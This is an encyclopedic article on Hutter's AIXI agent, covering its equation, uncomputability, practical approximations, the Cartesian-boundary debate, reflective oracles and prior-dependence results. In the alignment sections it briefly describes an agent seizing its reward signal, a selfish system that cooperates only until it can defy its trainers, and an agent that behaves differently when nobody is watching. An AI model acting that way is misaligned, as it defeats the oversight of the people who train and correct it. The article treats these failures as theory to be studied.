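# AIXI: Hutter's uncomputable optimal agent as a reference model for alignment theory

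## How AIXI is defined and what can be computed of it (from 2000)

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and collects as much reward from them as it can. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Swiss institute IDSIA, published the first version in a technical report in 2000 and a full treatment in a book in 2005. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the probability distribution the definition is based on. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have used it since at least 2003 as their standard example of an agent with unlimited computing power. They have argued over whether AIXI can represent itself as part of the world, whether it is optimal in any objective sense, and what its treatment of reward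 implies for the systems that engineers train.

Hutter argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a machine that drives a car, because nobody has defined a perfect solution to driving. A definition of ideal behaviour fills that gap even if no machine can follow it, since it separates what an agent should do from how to do it with limited computing power.

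### Actions, percepts and a prior over programs

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare, as when a chess-playing agent receives 1 for a won game and 0 at every other move. The actions and percepts so far make up the history, and a policy is any rule that gives an action for every history. Hutter modelled the agent and environment as two Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer) that exchange only actions and percepts and cannot read each other's working memory. Later critics called this separation the Cartesian boundary.

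Under ordinary decision theory, an agent that knew the true probabilities of its environment, which Hutter writes as μ, would follow the policy with the highest expected total reward. But the agent doesn't know μ, so Hutter turned to a theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Solomonoff wanted to know how probable a string of symbols is before any data have come in. Take a universal Turing machine U, which can run any program, and feed it coin flips instead of a program that someone wrote. The probability that its output starts with the string x is

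$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The weight of a program is simply the chance that the coin flips spell it out. A 3-bit program gets 1/8, a 13-bit program 1/8192. Every program that could have produced the data keeps some weight, and short programs carry more than long ones, so Occam's razor becomes a matter of arithmetic.

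To predict the next symbol, one divides the probability of the string with that symbol added by the probability of the string without it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the probabilities given by the true distribution μ whenever some program can compute μ. For sequences of bits, the expected squared errors, summed over all time, total at most about ½ ln 2 · K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. Because this sum over infinitely many predictions is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. Given the binary digits of π, for example, the method soon predicts each next digit with high probability.

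In this theory, a simple program is a short one, however long it takes to run. The theory measures how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computing it does. Hutter's example is RSA, a widely used cipher, which a short program can decrypt by first factoring the public key. Because this program is short, an agent built on Solomonoff's prior would need very little data to learn to decrypt RSA messages, even though the program would take impractically long to run by the usual methods.

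### The equation

Solomonoff's predictor does not affect the sequence it predicts. Hutter let the programs read the agent's actions as input, so an environment is a program q that takes in actions and prints percepts. Its weight is still 2 to the minus its length. AIXI learns simply by discarding programs whose output does not match the history, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The same definition covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

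AIXI plans by expectimax. To value an action, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow it, weighted by probability. For each percept, it looks for the best next action, which it values in the same way, and so on until the horizon, the last step whose reward counts. Minimax search in chess is similar, but it assumes the opponent's best reply instead of averaging.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of this in one line:

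$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\ldots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- k is the current cycle and m the last one that counts, so m sets the horizon.
- a, o and r with a number attached are the action, observation and reward of that cycle. The history fixes them up to cycle k−1; from cycle k onwards they stand for possibilities.
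- U is the universal Turing machine, q a program for it, and ℓ(q) the length of q in bits.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that print exactly these percepts when they read exactly these actions. Since the first k−1 percepts are the ones the agent really received, this is also where refuted programs drop out.
- The last sum as a whole gives the weight of one possible future. The weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number would not change which action comes out best.
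- The bracket holds the total reward still to come in that future.
- Each remaining Σ adds up over the possible percepts of one cycle, and each max picks the best action of one cycle. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose its next action.
- "arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum, where "max" would return the amount. The sign := means "is defined as".

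For example, suppose only two programs, of 3 and 5 bits, are consistent with the history. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 per step in both programs. Action B always gives 0 in the 3-bit program and 1 in the 5-bit program. We renumber the cycles from this point, so that m steps remain.

Always choosing A earns 0.5m. If AIXI tries B first, then with probability 0.8 it receives 0. That refutes the 5-bit program, and AIXI goes back to A for the other m−1 steps and earns 0.5(m−1). With probability 0.2 it receives 1, stays with B and earns m. The expected total is

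$$0.8\times 0.5(m-1)+0.2\,m = 0.6m-0.4$$

which is more than 0.5m only if m exceeds 4. With ten steps left, trying B first is worth 5.6 against 5 for staying with A. With three steps left it is worth 1.4 against 1.5, and AIXI never finds out what B does. Postponing the test does not pay, since every step of delay lowers the expected total by 0.1.

AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It tries B when the information is worth more over the remaining steps than the reward it gives up. The threshold of 4 in this case is the ratio of the two weights, so each extra bit in the second program doubles the threshold. If that program were 13 bits long, AIXI would try B only with more than 1,024 steps left. Program length depends on the machine U, so the decision does too. Hutter regarded this dependence as slight and called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrary element in the model.

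### What Hutter claimed for it

Between 2000 and 2005, Hutter defined an ordering of policies by intelligence and proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. In the ordering, one policy ranks at least as high as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest by construction. Pareto optimality means that no other policy gets at least as much reward as AIXI in every environment and strictly more in at least one.

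Another theorem is that, if the environment is computable, the probabilities AIXI assigns to future percepts converge to the true ones along the history its own actions generate. Hutter noted that this does not cover actions AIXI never takes. In the example, an agent that sticks to A predicts A's rewards perfectly but stays ignorant of B.

Hutter presented his broadest statement, that AIXI is "universally optimal", as something he expected to be true but had not proved. He also did not claim that AIXI would always do as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. He described two environments in which the first action leads irrevocably to reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, with the two actions swapped between the environments. No agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in can do well in both. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter,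 2015) later reached a negative verdict on the worth of the proved results.

### AIXI-tl

Hutter also constructed a version that a computer could run in principle. He wanted an agent at least as good as any program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t computation steps per cycle. No program can compute expected reward under ξ, the proper measure for comparing actions, so the agent cannot simply run all such programs in every cycle and take the best action that any of them proposes.

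Hutter got around this by requiring each candidate program to output a rating along with its action, as an estimate of its expected reward. A bad program could then be selected because its rating was too high, so Hutter admitted only programs that can be formally proved never to give a rating above their true expected reward under ξ, whatever the history. Such programs exist because the highest achievable value of that reward, before rescaling, can be approximated from below. A program can run the approximation for a fixed number of steps and output the result, which cannot exceed the true value.

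The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, write out every string of a chosen length and check which of them are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself. Keep those programs.
2. Throw away the ones longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for t steps. If a program has not finished by then, give it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action.
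4. Take the action of the program with the highest rating, receive the percept, and go back to step 3.

Each cycle takes on the order of t·2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, there are about 10^30 programs to run per cycle. The proof search requires even more computation on top of this, because it grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and a proof about a program is typically far longer than the program. Hutter conceded that a direct implementation was possible for toy problems at best.

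The procedure guarantees that AIXI-tl always matches or exceeds the rating of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Hutter listed gaps in this guarantee. A program may act well but be unable to justify its actions with a high rating, so AIXI-tl does not select it. A program may also be modest without having a short proof that it is. And since the selected program can change from cycle to cycle, a program may have to continue from a situation that a quite different program created.

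Alignment researchers often use the term AIXI-tl more loosely than Hutter does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote a summary for the online encyclopedia Arbital that describes AIXI-tl as AIXI restricted to hypotheses that are short and run fast. Hutter's construction instead restricts the candidate policies, and its proofs measure every rating against the full universal prior. Hutter did consider an agent close to Arbital's, with a prior that mixes only short and fast environments, but set it aside. Such an agent still has to search the whole expectimax tree, and it has an advantage only over other agents that search by brute force. Hutter remarked that a chess player of this kind plays very poorly in any reasonable time. The difference between the two definitions rarely matters for arguments that need only some finite but physically impossible computer, but it does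 matter for arguments that depend on what AIXI-tl can believe about its environment.

### How far AIXI is from computable

AIXI cannot be computed, whatever universal machine one picks. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Then one could build an environment that contains a copy of that program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's prior. By the prediction theorem, AIXI learns to predict the zeros that its own policy brings, so its expected reward approaches zero. But deviating is always worth at least w. AIXI's expected reward therefore eventually falls below w, and its best action is then to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

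An uncomputable function can still be limit computable, meaning that a program exists whose answers eventually settle on the right one, with no signal of when they have. Hutter thought in 2003 that AIXI's actions had this property, and he repeated the claim in the 2012 survey. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that in general they do not. The question mattered to Hutter and Jan Leike, then his colleague at the Australian National University, because they believed that an ideal that is not even limit computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

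They found two obstacles, one of which is ties. In the example above, with exactly four steps left, trying B and staying with A are both worth 2, so either choice is fine. But a program that only has ever-improving estimates of the two values may rank A first, then B, then A again, and never settle on one.

The other obstacle is the infinite-horizon definition of AIXI in Hutter's 2005 book, which discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. Some programs in the prior stop printing percepts at some point, which can be thought of as the world ending. The definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. An agent following it would therefore choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless future with no reward over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. Maximising expected reward should not lead to this choice, and the definition also makes the value harder to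 compute.

Leike and Hutter removed the second obstacle by counting every reward received before the end. They removed the first by requiring the agent to be only epsilon-optimal, which means the value of its actions is always within a small margin, epsilon, of the best. Such an agent can ignore near-ties, and with the corrected definition it is limit computable even for an infinite horizon. The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses little value in the long run.

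The proof that AIXI is not limit computable is limited to the infinite-horizon definition from the 2005 book and establishes the result for at least one particular choice of universal machine. For the one-line equation with its finite m, Leike and Hutter proved that the exact agent is at most one level above limit computable, but did not prove that it is above limit computable at all. In the journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017), they adopted the corrected definition throughout and called it "arguably the correct one".

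Another result shows that AIXI's uncomputability comes from its prior over all programs. If the agent already knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, an ordinary program can find epsilon-optimal actions by searching an enormous but finite tree of actions and percepts. No program can compute the prior, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print the next percept.

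### The Monte Carlo approximation of 2011

Building a working agent meant giving up that prior. An early attempt handled repeated two-player games with two moves each, such as the prisoner's dilemma, which are small enough for brute force. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three co-authors published a more ambitious attempt, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaced both halves of the equation with methods that run on an ordinary computer.

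MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the sum over all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a data compression technique. CTW predicts each bit from the bits just before it and averages over many ways of choosing how far back to look. The agent also replaces the full expectimax with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. As Aslanides and Everitt explain in *AIXI Tutorial Part II*, the search expands only branches that show promising rewards or high uncertainty. DeepMind's AlphaZero later used a related search to play chess, Go and shogi.

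The agent learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with three cards) and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter considered this a practical breakthrough that answered the complaint that his work was only theory. He thought a variant might learn hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s. The results are evidence that one learning agent could cope with several small games, but they are much weaker evidence about AIXI. The substitution that made the agent practical also removed its universality, because a context tree of limited depth cannot capture regularities that depend on events further back than the tree reaches. Hutter still wanted to see several extensions, including long-term memory.

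## Alignment researchers adopt AIXI and ask whether it can represent itself (from 2003)

Alignment researchers first used AIXI in an argument about a different system. In early 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky was trying to persuade the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that he was not ready to build a mind smarter than a human. Goertzel, who was developing a system called Novamente, expected experiments to show whether a moral AI required a systematic theory. Yudkowsky replied that some mistakes give no warning. A purely selfish system behaves well as long as its programmers can punish it, so its training seems to succeed until the system is strong enough to stop cooperating.

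Objections of this kind rarely settled anything, because the builder of an unfinished system could always answer that some later feature would fix the problem. That answer is unavailable for AIXI, which is fully specified by an equation. Yudkowsky called it an "acid test of your intuitions", since anyone who trusts a training method can apply it to the equation and work out the result. He asked Goertzel to accept a "practice loss" if Goertzel had failed to notice that his own strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity. Goertzel answered that he had not thought hard about AIXI, and that what he spotted in a few spare moments was no guide to what his team would spot in a system they knew well. This is a reasonable defence of his team, but supporters of a training method that fails on AIXI still need to name the feature of their own system that would make the method succeed there.

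### A game against a copy

Yudkowsky also claimed that some physically possible problems are easy for people but beyond AIXI even in principle. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, guessed that he meant Gödel statements, which are true but unprovable within a given mathematical system. Yudkowsky said that AIXI-tl would learn to classify those from rewards at least as well as a person could. His example of a problem beyond AIXI was a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself.

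In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice under standard game theory. But two exact copies in identical situations make the same choice, so they get either 3 each or 1 each. A player who understands this can cooperate and get 3. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Status of Superrationality*, generalised the point into what he called the Golden Law: one should choose as if one's decision also fixed the output of every sufficiently similar decision process. He acknowledged that most game theorists disagreed with him about what counts as rational.

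AIXI cannot reach this conclusion in the same way. Its hypotheses are all programs, and AIXI is not a program, so it has no hypothesis under which the other player runs the same calculation. It may still do better if the game repeats. Two copies with identical histories always make the same move, so each observes that the other's moves match its own. A very short program predicts that this will continue, and nothing in the history contradicts it. An AIXI that gives this program enough weight will cooperate. The example is therefore strongest for a game played once, where the agent cannot observe the match and has to infer it from knowing what it is.

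### The perfect rolling sphere

By 2015 AIXI was a standard example in the field. On Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) called it the "perfect rolling sphere" of advanced agent theory, after the idealised objects in physics exercises. No real ball is perfectly round, but a student who cannot picture a perfect sphere rolling will not understand the more complicated cases.

The comparison relies on unbounded analysis, the study of what an agent would do with unlimited computing power. If nobody can describe a safe agent even on that assumption, the obstacle is conceptual and faster computers will not remove it; otherwise, the remaining problem is efficiency. Arbital's *AIXI* presents the line between what people do and don't know how to do with unlimited computing power as an important frontier for research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded under another name,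 gave a related reason for working on theory in its technical research agenda. It argued that a system which merely seems to meet the requirements is not good enough, and that researchers need a formal understanding of why they should trust it.

Sceptics answered that intelligence is easy with infinite resources and that this has not helped anyone build real AI, since the approximations of AIXI that can be run are weak. This is a stronger objection to AIXI as a design than as a test, because a fault that persists with unlimited computing power cannot be due to a shortage of it. Whether a real system has the same fault depends on whether it shares the feature of AIXI that causes it.

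Besides unbounded analysis, Yudkowsky listed three ideas that AIXI illustrates. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. AIXI fits this because it maximises whatever numbers it receives as rewards. AIXI also serves as the example of an agent that seizes control of its reward signal. Most of the mathematics since then has come from work on the third idea, the Cartesian boundary.

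### The anvil

The boundary is named after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking that the game is computing the player. A robot running an approximation of AIXI would be an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about.

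Yudkowsky gave the example of AIXI controlling a robot and giving some weight to the hypothesis that dropping an anvil on the robot's head brings a large reward. AIXI will test the hypothesis if the value of the information seems to outweigh the harm. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI leaves out the main harm because it cannot represent an outside event that changes its own computation. Its expectimax calculation assumes that it will take the best action at every future step, including the steps after the anvil has landed.

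Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, developed the argument as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI called Xia. Xia first proposes training the robot by lowering its reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger sees three difficulties. The agent learns to avoid what its trainers think is deadly, which may not include unfamiliar dangers. It also learns to expect only small, brief punishments, and might accept them for the chance of a large reward afterward. To deter it, the expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn. Finally, an agent this good at prediction will learn that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and will have reason to test what happens when nobody is there.

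Xia then proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict an end to its percepts. Bensinger answers that a program that reproduces the history and then halts is always longer than some program that reproduces it and continues. If the halting rule takes 20 extra bits, the program that predicts death has about a millionth of the weight of the one that continues. Bensinger thinks death looks about as improbable to AIXI as the end of the universe would look to someone deciding whether to use a toaster again after a terrible morning with it.

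The same boundary limits what AIXI can learn from other agents. People who see what a drug does to others can infer what it would do to themselves, because they assume they are the same kind of creature. AIXI can predict those other people as accurately as anyone, but it has no reason to think it is like them. It also does not represent its own thinking as a physical process. If it ran on a robot whose processor gives off heat, it might learn that the room warms up after difficult questions, but AIXI's equation does not represent the heat as a consequence of deliberating.

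Self-improvement is a problem for the computable versions of AIXI. A physical AIXI-tl could benefit from a faster processor, but it assumes that the same calculation will choose all its future actions. Bensinger concluded that it would upgrade itself only as a trick that earns reward, and that Cartesian agents would not undergo an intelligence explosion, a runaway series of self-improvements. This is compatible with the claim on Arbital that AIXI could tear apart a god like tinfoil only because the ideal AIXI already has unlimited computing power and needs no upgrade.

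Bensinger also argued that AIXI-tl is too big to appear among its own hypotheses. This is true of Arbital's version but not of Hutter's, whose prior can include AIXI-tl because AIXI-tl is computable. However, none of the candidate programs in Hutter's version could simulate the whole procedure within its own t steps.

### The defenders' replies

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument. One denied that death needs special treatment, arguing that for choosing actions, receiving nothing is effectively the same as receiving an unchanging black image with a fixed, possibly minimal, reward, and that AIXI considers every computable version of the second case. The specialist added that an AIXI that has not yet learned that anvils are dangerous is in the same position as any other learner, including a child.

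The specialist dealt with damage in a similar way. If an accident in cycle 718 crosses two wires, so that the command for the left arm now moves the right arm, AIXI can model this as an environment in which the action's effect changes at cycle 718. Some program in the prior describes the damage as long as it alters actions or observations in a computable way. Another of the specialists thought the argument was good philosophy but relevant only to an AIXI far beyond human intelligence. Hutter also held that dualism need not harm an agent in practice. Many people believe that their minds are separate from their bodies and still avoid dangers such as cliffs, which gives this view some support.

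Who is right depends on which program is the shortest that fits the history. Such a program could simulate the physical world, with a few extra lines that connect AIXI to the robot. If those lines pass AIXI's actions through the simulated processor, the program predicts that AIXI will lose all control when the processor is crushed, so AIXI has a reason to protect it. If they send the actions straight to the motors, AIXI will expect to keep moving the arms after the processor is gone. Both programs fit everything that happened before the accident. The definition of AIXI does not determine which is shorter, so neither side has shown what AIXI would do with the anvil.

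Some programs in AIXI's prior stop printing percepts, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. In 2016, Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. Under this interpretation, death needs no special symbol, and the agent's value after death is exactly 0.

Whether the agent prefers to live or die therefore depends on where zero falls on its reward scale. If ten steps remain and staying alive brings a reward of 0.5 per step, living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, living is worth −5 and dying is still worth 0, so the same agent prefers to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where every history has the same length, subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy loses the same amount.

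They also proved that the agent grows more confident of surviving the longer it lives. Each time the agent survives a step, a hypothesis that gives a 50% chance of death at every step loses half its weight relative to one that rules death out. After ten steps, its relative weight has fallen by a factor of 1,024. Hypotheses that predict death only under an anvil lose no weight before an anvil falls, but the agent can never collect evidence for them either.

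These replies refute the claim that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its percepts end, and they show that the prior covers many kinds of damage. They do not answer Bensinger's point about memory, because AIXI takes its history as given and cannot check whether someone altered the record. Nor do they answer the complaint that AIXI lies outside its own hypotheses. Nate Soares of MIRI, who also wrote about an embodied AIXI in 2014, had claimed little more than this. He said that the model left out what he was looking for and that building general AI is not just a matter of approximating AIXI ever more closely, but he did not say that Solomonoff's rule is incapable of learning the relevant facts.

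### Two AIXIs and the grain of truth

The exclusion becomes a precise mathematical problem when two AIXIs interact. Each is part of the other's environment, but AIXI is uncomputable and its prior covers only environments that a program can simulate. The prior therefore gives the true environment zero weight. Game theorists say that such a prior lacks a grain of truth. The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities no longer applies, and each agent may mispredict the other forever.

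Adding more hypotheses does not help by itself. If the programs could consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, the class would include more environments. But the best agent for this larger class is harder to compute than the environments in it, so the class still excludes a second such agent. The same problem recurs with the next, more powerful oracle.

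Benja Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor avoided this regress in 2015 with a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may flip coins and consult the oracle itself. The oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, which keeps it consistent even when a program tries to contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite. A fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

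An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose their expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(V_A-V_B)=0.65$$

and asks whether this exceeds ½. The answer is yes, so it takes A. If the two values were equal, the oracle could answer either way, and either action would be fine. This deals with the ties that kept the original AIXI from being limit computable. It also means that the best agent for the class of oracle programs is itself an oracle program. Two such agents can each give the other positive weight.

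In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a limit computable reflective oracle exists. Wyeth and Hutter consider the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. It has a randomized algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. No one has shown that exact AIXI has such an algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter see reflective AIXI's unlimited computing power as its main weakness, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement.

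An agent with a grain of truth can learn to predict another agent, but it won't necessarily act well. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found that agents that always choose the action with the highest expected reward can keep acting suboptimally in an unknown environment, even in the long run. Agents that pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains much by changing strategy alone. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only such equilibrium is for both to defect. Reflective oracles therefore fix AIXI's predictions about its copy but don't produce the cooperation Yudkowsky asked for in 2003. A 2025 follow-up by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the construction to arbitrary computable games, whether or not the players know the rules.

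### Agents that predict their own actions

Self-AIXI, which Hutter and several co-authors introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It learns to predict its own actions from its past behaviour. It estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then acted as it predicts, and takes the best one, instead of searching the whole expectimax tree. Its performance converges to AIXI's under suitable conditions. One is that the policies it considers include an optimal one, and the 2025 follow-up shows that reflective oracles can satisfy this.

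Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone much further in 2012, with a model in which the agent is only a set of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. They instead examined the most obvious repair to AIXI, which researchers had generally assumed, without proof, would fail. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so the same programs must predict both actions and percepts.

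This changes how the agent learns from its own actions. Suppose two programs have equal weight. The first assigns action A probability 0.9 and always gives a reward of 1. The second assigns A probability 0.1 and always gives a reward of 0. The action doesn't affect the reward in either program, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 whatever it does. For joint AIXI, taking A is evidence for the first program and raises its probability to 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 for A and only 0.1 for B. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it indicates, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes.

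Wyeth and Hutter tested the repair in about the simplest environment there is, where action 1 gets a reward of 1 and action 0 gets a reward of 0, so the percept copies the action. Since an agent of this kind is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, they could assume nothing useful about its actions, so they let an adversary choose them. For some sequences of actions, the predictions never settle on the copying rule, though a person would see it at once. The probability that joint AIXI's prior gives to the whole sequence of true percepts falls to zero, while under AIXI's own prior it stays above a fixed positive number. This happens only if the adversary's sequence of actions is uncomputable.

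Part of the trouble comes from the missing probability that Martin, Everitt and Hutter had interpreted as death. A normalised version divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their total, so that they add up to 1. It eventually predicts every deterministic environment correctly, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance. Joint AIXI might also never choose the harmful sequences when left to itself, so the negative result does not prove that it would behave badly.

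Wyeth and Hutter mention another variant that turns each program into an environment before mixing them. A program then gains weight only by predicting percepts well, not by predicting the agent's actions. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's prior does, so it avoids the failure with the copying rule.

Embedded universal predictive intelligence, a framework from November 2025, applies self-prediction to agents that resemble each other. Its motivation is that the most impressive results with several learning agents come from games of pure competition or pure cooperation, while negotiations usually mix the two. An agent in this framework predicts its own actions and percepts together and treats itself as one more uncertain part of the world. If other agents run similar algorithms, it can learn something about them from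 what it learns about itself.

Resemblance between agents matters because a shared policy shortens the program that describes the world. Suppose a policy takes 200 bits to write down. Self-AIXI weights its own policy and its environment independently, so if the environment contains a copy of the agent, the policy is counted twice and contributes a factor of 2^−400. A single program for the whole world can store the policy once and run it in both places, which takes only slightly more than 200 bits. An agent with this kind of prior can take its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate too, and so reach forms of cooperation that agents who model themselves as separate from the world cannot. Joint AIXI made the same inference when it preferred A in the example above, where the action had no influence on the reward. Anyone who thinks that choice was a mistake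 will think the cooperation is a mistake too, which is the dispute Yudkowsky had with the game theorists in 2003.

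## Leike and Hutter show that optimality depends on the prior (from 2015)

Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, but before 2015 there was reason to hope that AIXI would do well with any choice. A universal machine can run another machine's programs if given a compiler, a fixed piece of code that translates them. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the compiler.

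Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. An ordinary machine gives a string of a million coin flips a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Müller defines a rigged machine that prints this string when its input is 0, and when its input starts with 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The rigged machine is also universal, but it gives the string a probability above ½. This hardly harms a predictor. If the data differ from the string, the first mismatch rules out the short program, and every other program is only one bit longer than before. That bit raises Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error by about 0.35.

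*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a conjecture that AIXI was similarly robust and would eventually act as well as possible in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it does not, because an agent that has stopped testing an option cannot notice if the option later improves. This left open whether AIXI succeeds in easier settings, such as bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that nobody can guarantee even this without specifying the universal Turing machine that defines AIXI's prior.

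### The dogmatic prior

Their main construction can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule. Choose a computable policy, such as "always take action A", and an ordinary universal prior ξ. Then define a punishing environment H. As long as the agent follows the policy, H produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

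$$\xi' = \tfrac12 H + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

ξ′ still assigns positive weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior, and an agent that maximises expected reward under it is an AIXI.

While the agent follows the policy, H and ξ assign the same probability to everything it receives. No percept counts against H, whose share of the total weight stays at

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

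With ε = 0.1, this share is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure value as average reward per step. Deviating has an expected value of 0 under H and at most 1 under ξ, so its overall expected value is at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091. If A yields 0.5 per step, AIXI stays with A forever, even if B would actually give 1 every time. The proof requires only that the chosen policy's expected value under ξ always exceeds ε, and ε can be made as small as necessary.

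In the earlier example with two programs, AIXI tried B once the horizon was long enough. A longer horizon does not help here, because the expected punishment lasts as long as the possible gain.

Leike and Hutter estimate that the machine behind this prior needs a compiler of only 4 bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.1. Those 4 bits raise the bound on a predictor's total squared error by about 1.4, but in the example they cause AIXI to lose half the available reward at every step.

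Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. Every program on the prior's machine starts with m extra bits, one for each cycle, which determine whether the machine swaps the agent's action before the rest of the program reads it. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent expects the same outcome whichever action it chooses. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits and the construction fails for an agent that lives longer than m steps.

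### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

These priors also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here ν ranges over the environments, w is each environment's weight, and V is the expected discounted reward of π in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the score and the agent use the same machine.

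Changing the machine that defines the score can almost reverse the ranking. Suppose AIXI's first action is A, and the new machine gives 99% of the weight to an environment where starting with A leads to a reward of 0 forever and starting with anything else leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Some other machine makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. If the score is kept fixed and the agent is changed instead, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a sufficiently bad policy scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.

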